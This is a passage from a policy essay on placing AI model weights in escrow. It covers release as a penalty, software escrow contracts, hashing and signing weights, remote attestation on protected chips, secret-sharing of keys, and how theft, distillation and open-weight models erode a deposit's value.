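Giving a rival access to the model would penalize a cheat by ending its monopoly, though the cheat would keep its own copy. Suppose that breaking a promise is worth $40 billion to a government because only it has a particular model, and that a rival with the same model would cut this to $10 billion. If the chance of release is one half, the government still expects to gain $25 billion by cheating. Release makes cheating less attractive, but it would need to be combined with another penalty.

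Releasing the weights to a rival as a penalty also has side effects that the loss of a uranium deposit does not. If the model is dangerous, the penalty gives it to a second government, and other countries might consider that worse than the original breach. The rival gains from a release, so it has a reason to allege breaches that never happened. A government planning to cheat would probably use a newer model that it had not deposited, so the rule would have to treat a late deposit as a breach.

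Preservation is the least contentious use of escrow. A company that withdraws a model may later need it to answer a lawsuit, and investigators may want to rerun it after an accident. An independent custodian could keep it even if the company went bankrupt. The deposit would need to include the code and settings as well as the weights, and preferably some of the chips the model runs on.

### Escrow between companies

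Businesses that depend on a supplier's software have long used escrow in case the supplier fails. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, a model contract for online software, gives the depositor 20 business days to upload "a complete copy" of the material. After each new release, the depositor must deposit another copy with the updated source code. These terms imply that the depositor keeps the original and goes on using it.

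The same arrangement now extends to AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* lists weights, training data, instructions to the model and deployment settings among the things a supplier or user can deposit. The usual triggers for release include the supplier's insolvency or closure, a material breach of contract and a failure to maintain the system after formal notice. Customers can also negotiate triggers specific to AI, such as the withdrawal of a model without enough time to adapt. The escrow agent notifies the supplier and allows time for a dispute before releasing anything. The customer then receives a right to use the material for its own system, while the provider typically keeps ownership of the underlying model.

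These triggers are enforceable in court and much more precise than the Tehran Declaration's, which let Iran reclaim its uranium if the other side had not "respected" the text. But the contract solves an easier problem, because the customer wants the supplier to keep a working copy and worries only that the deposit will be incomplete or out of date. Its purpose is similar to a fuel bank's. Such a contract would not help a government that wanted a rival to stop using a model.

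### Fingerprints for weights

A custodian that only has to identify a model can hold a hash instead of the weights. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The common formula SHA-256 produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one of the model's billions of weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

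Companies already sign models this way. Nvidia describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model and puts one digital signature on the whole bundle, so a buyer can detect any alteration. Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, defines a signature on the hash of the weights themselves. It is an individual's draft with no official standing.

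Hashes also allow what Harack and colleagues call cryptographic escrow. A government commits to a piece of information now by lodging its hash and reveals the information later, on an agreed date or when challenged. It can't alter the information in between, because the altered version would no longer match the hash. The two sides could begin with a long gap between commitment and disclosure and shorten it as trust grew.

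However, a hash identifies one exact file, and a developer can make a nearly equivalent model with a different hash by rounding the weights, which is called quantization. Sharif's draft includes a separate signed record for quantization that can link the two versions, but a dishonest developer would not create one.

### Checking which model is running

Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one the developer uses. Recent processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's operating system cannot read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how such a machine can report on itself to someone far away, a process called remote attestation. Applied to a test of a model, it would run roughly as follows:

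1. The developer and the inspectors agree on the code that may run, and record the hashes of the code and the weights.
2. The inspectors send the machine a random number, so that its operator can't reply with an old report.
3. The processor hashes the software in its protected area, then signs this hash and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The inspectors check the signature, the random number and the hash.
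5. If all three are correct, they let the test begin.

The approved software can then hash the weights as it loads them. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this once at startup, and every later report refers to the same hash. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing the hash from the test with the hash from everyday use. Inspectors could also tie the model to its training by rerunning part of the training and hashing the result.

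The protected area can also keep each side's information confidential. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a regulator learns nothing directly about the model, and the machine's operator can't see the test questions, so the developer can't prepare the model for them.

### Why rival states could not yet rely on it

Scher and Thiergart think the method is nearly solved in principle but may fail against a well-resourced state. In late 2024 they noted that Nvidia's version worked only on single H100 chips, while large models need many. Engineers have since made progress on protecting groups of chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer chips also encrypt the links between chips, and release the keys for a protected session only after attestation succeeds.

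Their other objections remain. Nvidia did not design the feature to resist advanced physical attacks, and AI chips have not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks on protected hardware, disclosed in 2025. Both require physical access to the machine, so they are harder to carry out in closely guarded data centres. But guards help only if they work for someone both sides trust. When a government tests its own model in its own building, the guards answer to the party that might cheat. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would address this problem better than another layer of encryption.

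Trusting the signature also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that an American company had not given its government a way to forge reports, and an American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that if existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair, trustworthy tests between states could be several years away. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more hopeful and suggests using today's protected hardware for international checks while engineers develop something better. That seems reasonable for promises whose breach would do limited harm.

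A mathematical proof that a certain model produced a certain answer would remove the need to trust any chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing proofs take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of weights. The paper's method takes milliseconds, but its security argument relies on measurable differences between models that behave differently, so it may be less useful against a developer that replaces the approved model with a closely related one.

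### Locking the weights and splitting the key

A developer could also tie a model to approved machines, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to do this. The owner can encrypt the weights so that only a verified protected area of the hardware can decrypt them. The owner can also make correct results depend on tiny physical irregularities unique to one chip. Or a factory can build the weights permanently into a chip's transistors.

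Scher and Thiergart mention a more speculative option. Models process information in layers, and a small part of the calculation, perhaps one layer, could be restricted to a monitored data centre while the rest runs anywhere. No copy would work without the centre, so a custodian holding that layer could switch the model off by withholding it. One difficulty they list is that the owner might be able to reconstruct the layer, which would defeat the scheme.

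If the weights are encrypted, a custodian can hold the key instead of the weights, and several custodians can share it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. If the secret key is 7, for example, its owner can choose the line y = 7 + 3x and give each of three custodians one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two custodians can combine their points to draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, but one custodian can't, because infinitely many lines pass through any one point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. With a curve that takes three points to determine, five custodians can each hold a point and any three of them can recover the key.

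The table compares such rules using invented figures. Each holder is available 90 percent of the time when the custodians need to open the deposit, and the depositor has a 10 percent chance of bribing or coercing any given holder.

| Who must agree | Chance that a proper release succeeds | Chance that the depositor can open the deposit improperly |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 90% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.9% |
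| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

A three-of-five split is better than a single custodian on both counts, but only if the holders are independent. If one government controls three of them, the depositor again has only one party to persuade. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about using split keys to trace the owners of AI agents in China. It argues that the institutions holding the shares would in practice be state appointees, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". The paper also warns of the work involved in managing and replacing keys nationwide, and of the risk that too few holders will be available.

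The holders must never put the key together where someone could copy it. They could send their shares to a protected area of a chip that has passed attestation, but the arrangement would then be only as secure as the chip. The depositor must also never have had the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights. A developer that trained its model normally and encrypted it afterwards may still have an unencrypted copy.

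### How the value drains away

A developer can lose its lead over rivals while the weights it deposited sit untouched, most quickly through theft. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that one compromised employee could take years of research in minutes. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security, but the warning is consistent with how small the files are. A thief can also remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. Every custodian that holds a full copy gives thieves another target, so escrow can make theft more likely.

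A rival can also train its own model on the deposited model's answers, a technique called distillation that requires no access to the weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving users less detailed output, adding noise to it, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they still consider the problem open for many uses. The IETF's *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), another draft, would use attestation to protect information that a developer wants to restrict more tightly than ordinary answers, but rivals can still train on the ordinary answers that every customer receives.

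Even without theft or distillation, public models catch up. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. If a custodian locked away a leading model, anyone could therefore download a roughly comparable one about four months later.

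The same gap limits the value of weights as collateral. The custodian could threaten to publish the model but couldn't take it away from its owner. Suppose a lead over open models is worth $5 billion a month to the owner. The threat then puts $20 billion at stake on the day of the deposit, $10 billion after two months and nothing after four. Even the smallest deposit in the chip examples had to exceed $80 billion. The owner would have to deposit each new model as soon as it finished training. Publishing a model to punish its owner would give it to everyone, including people who would misuse it. Models that a company keeps for internal use may be more than four months ahead, which would make them better collateral, but developers would be least willing to hand those over.

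### When weights would behave like a stockpile

Weights would start to resemble uranium if inspectors could verify that only one copy existed and if that copy could run only inside hardware nobody could open. Both conditions are needed, because an owner with a single unlocked copy could make another, and a locked copy gives little assurance if an unlocked one exists elsewhere.

Verifying that only one copy of the weights exists would have to begin before training. The developer would train the model in a monitored data centre, on protected chips that encrypted every saved version with a key the developer did not hold. Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar for deployed models, with strong security to keep the weights inside one closely monitored data centre. The chips would also have to resist physical extraction, a threat Barnett thinks is most likely to come from the developer.

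Gekker and colleagues propose a hardware device called a "secure weight module". It would store the weights in memory that can be written only once, while a separate area handled questions and answers. The two would be connected only by fixed paths that could not carry the weights out. The device would have no operating system to attack and would erase itself if it detected tampering. They think such modules could support international agreements. Leading firms estimate that they need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against the most capable states, and a complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues also raise the question of who would create, hold and replace the keys. On today's protected chips, the manufacturer does this by default, an arrangement that rival governments are unlikely to accept.

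A custodian could count such modules, move them abroad and destroy them. Weights built into transistors would be even more like a physical stockpile. However, the design files sent to the factory would also contain the weights, and inspectors would have to account for every copy of those files.

The deposit would then delay its owner for as long as it takes to train a replacement. Iran was in roughly this position after 2015, when it had shipped out its uranium but kept its scientists and centrifuges. The delay would last only while other rules limited the owner's chips, slowed the improvement of training methods and kept equally capable models from being published. Barnett expects containing a catastrophically dangerous model to cost far more than never training it.
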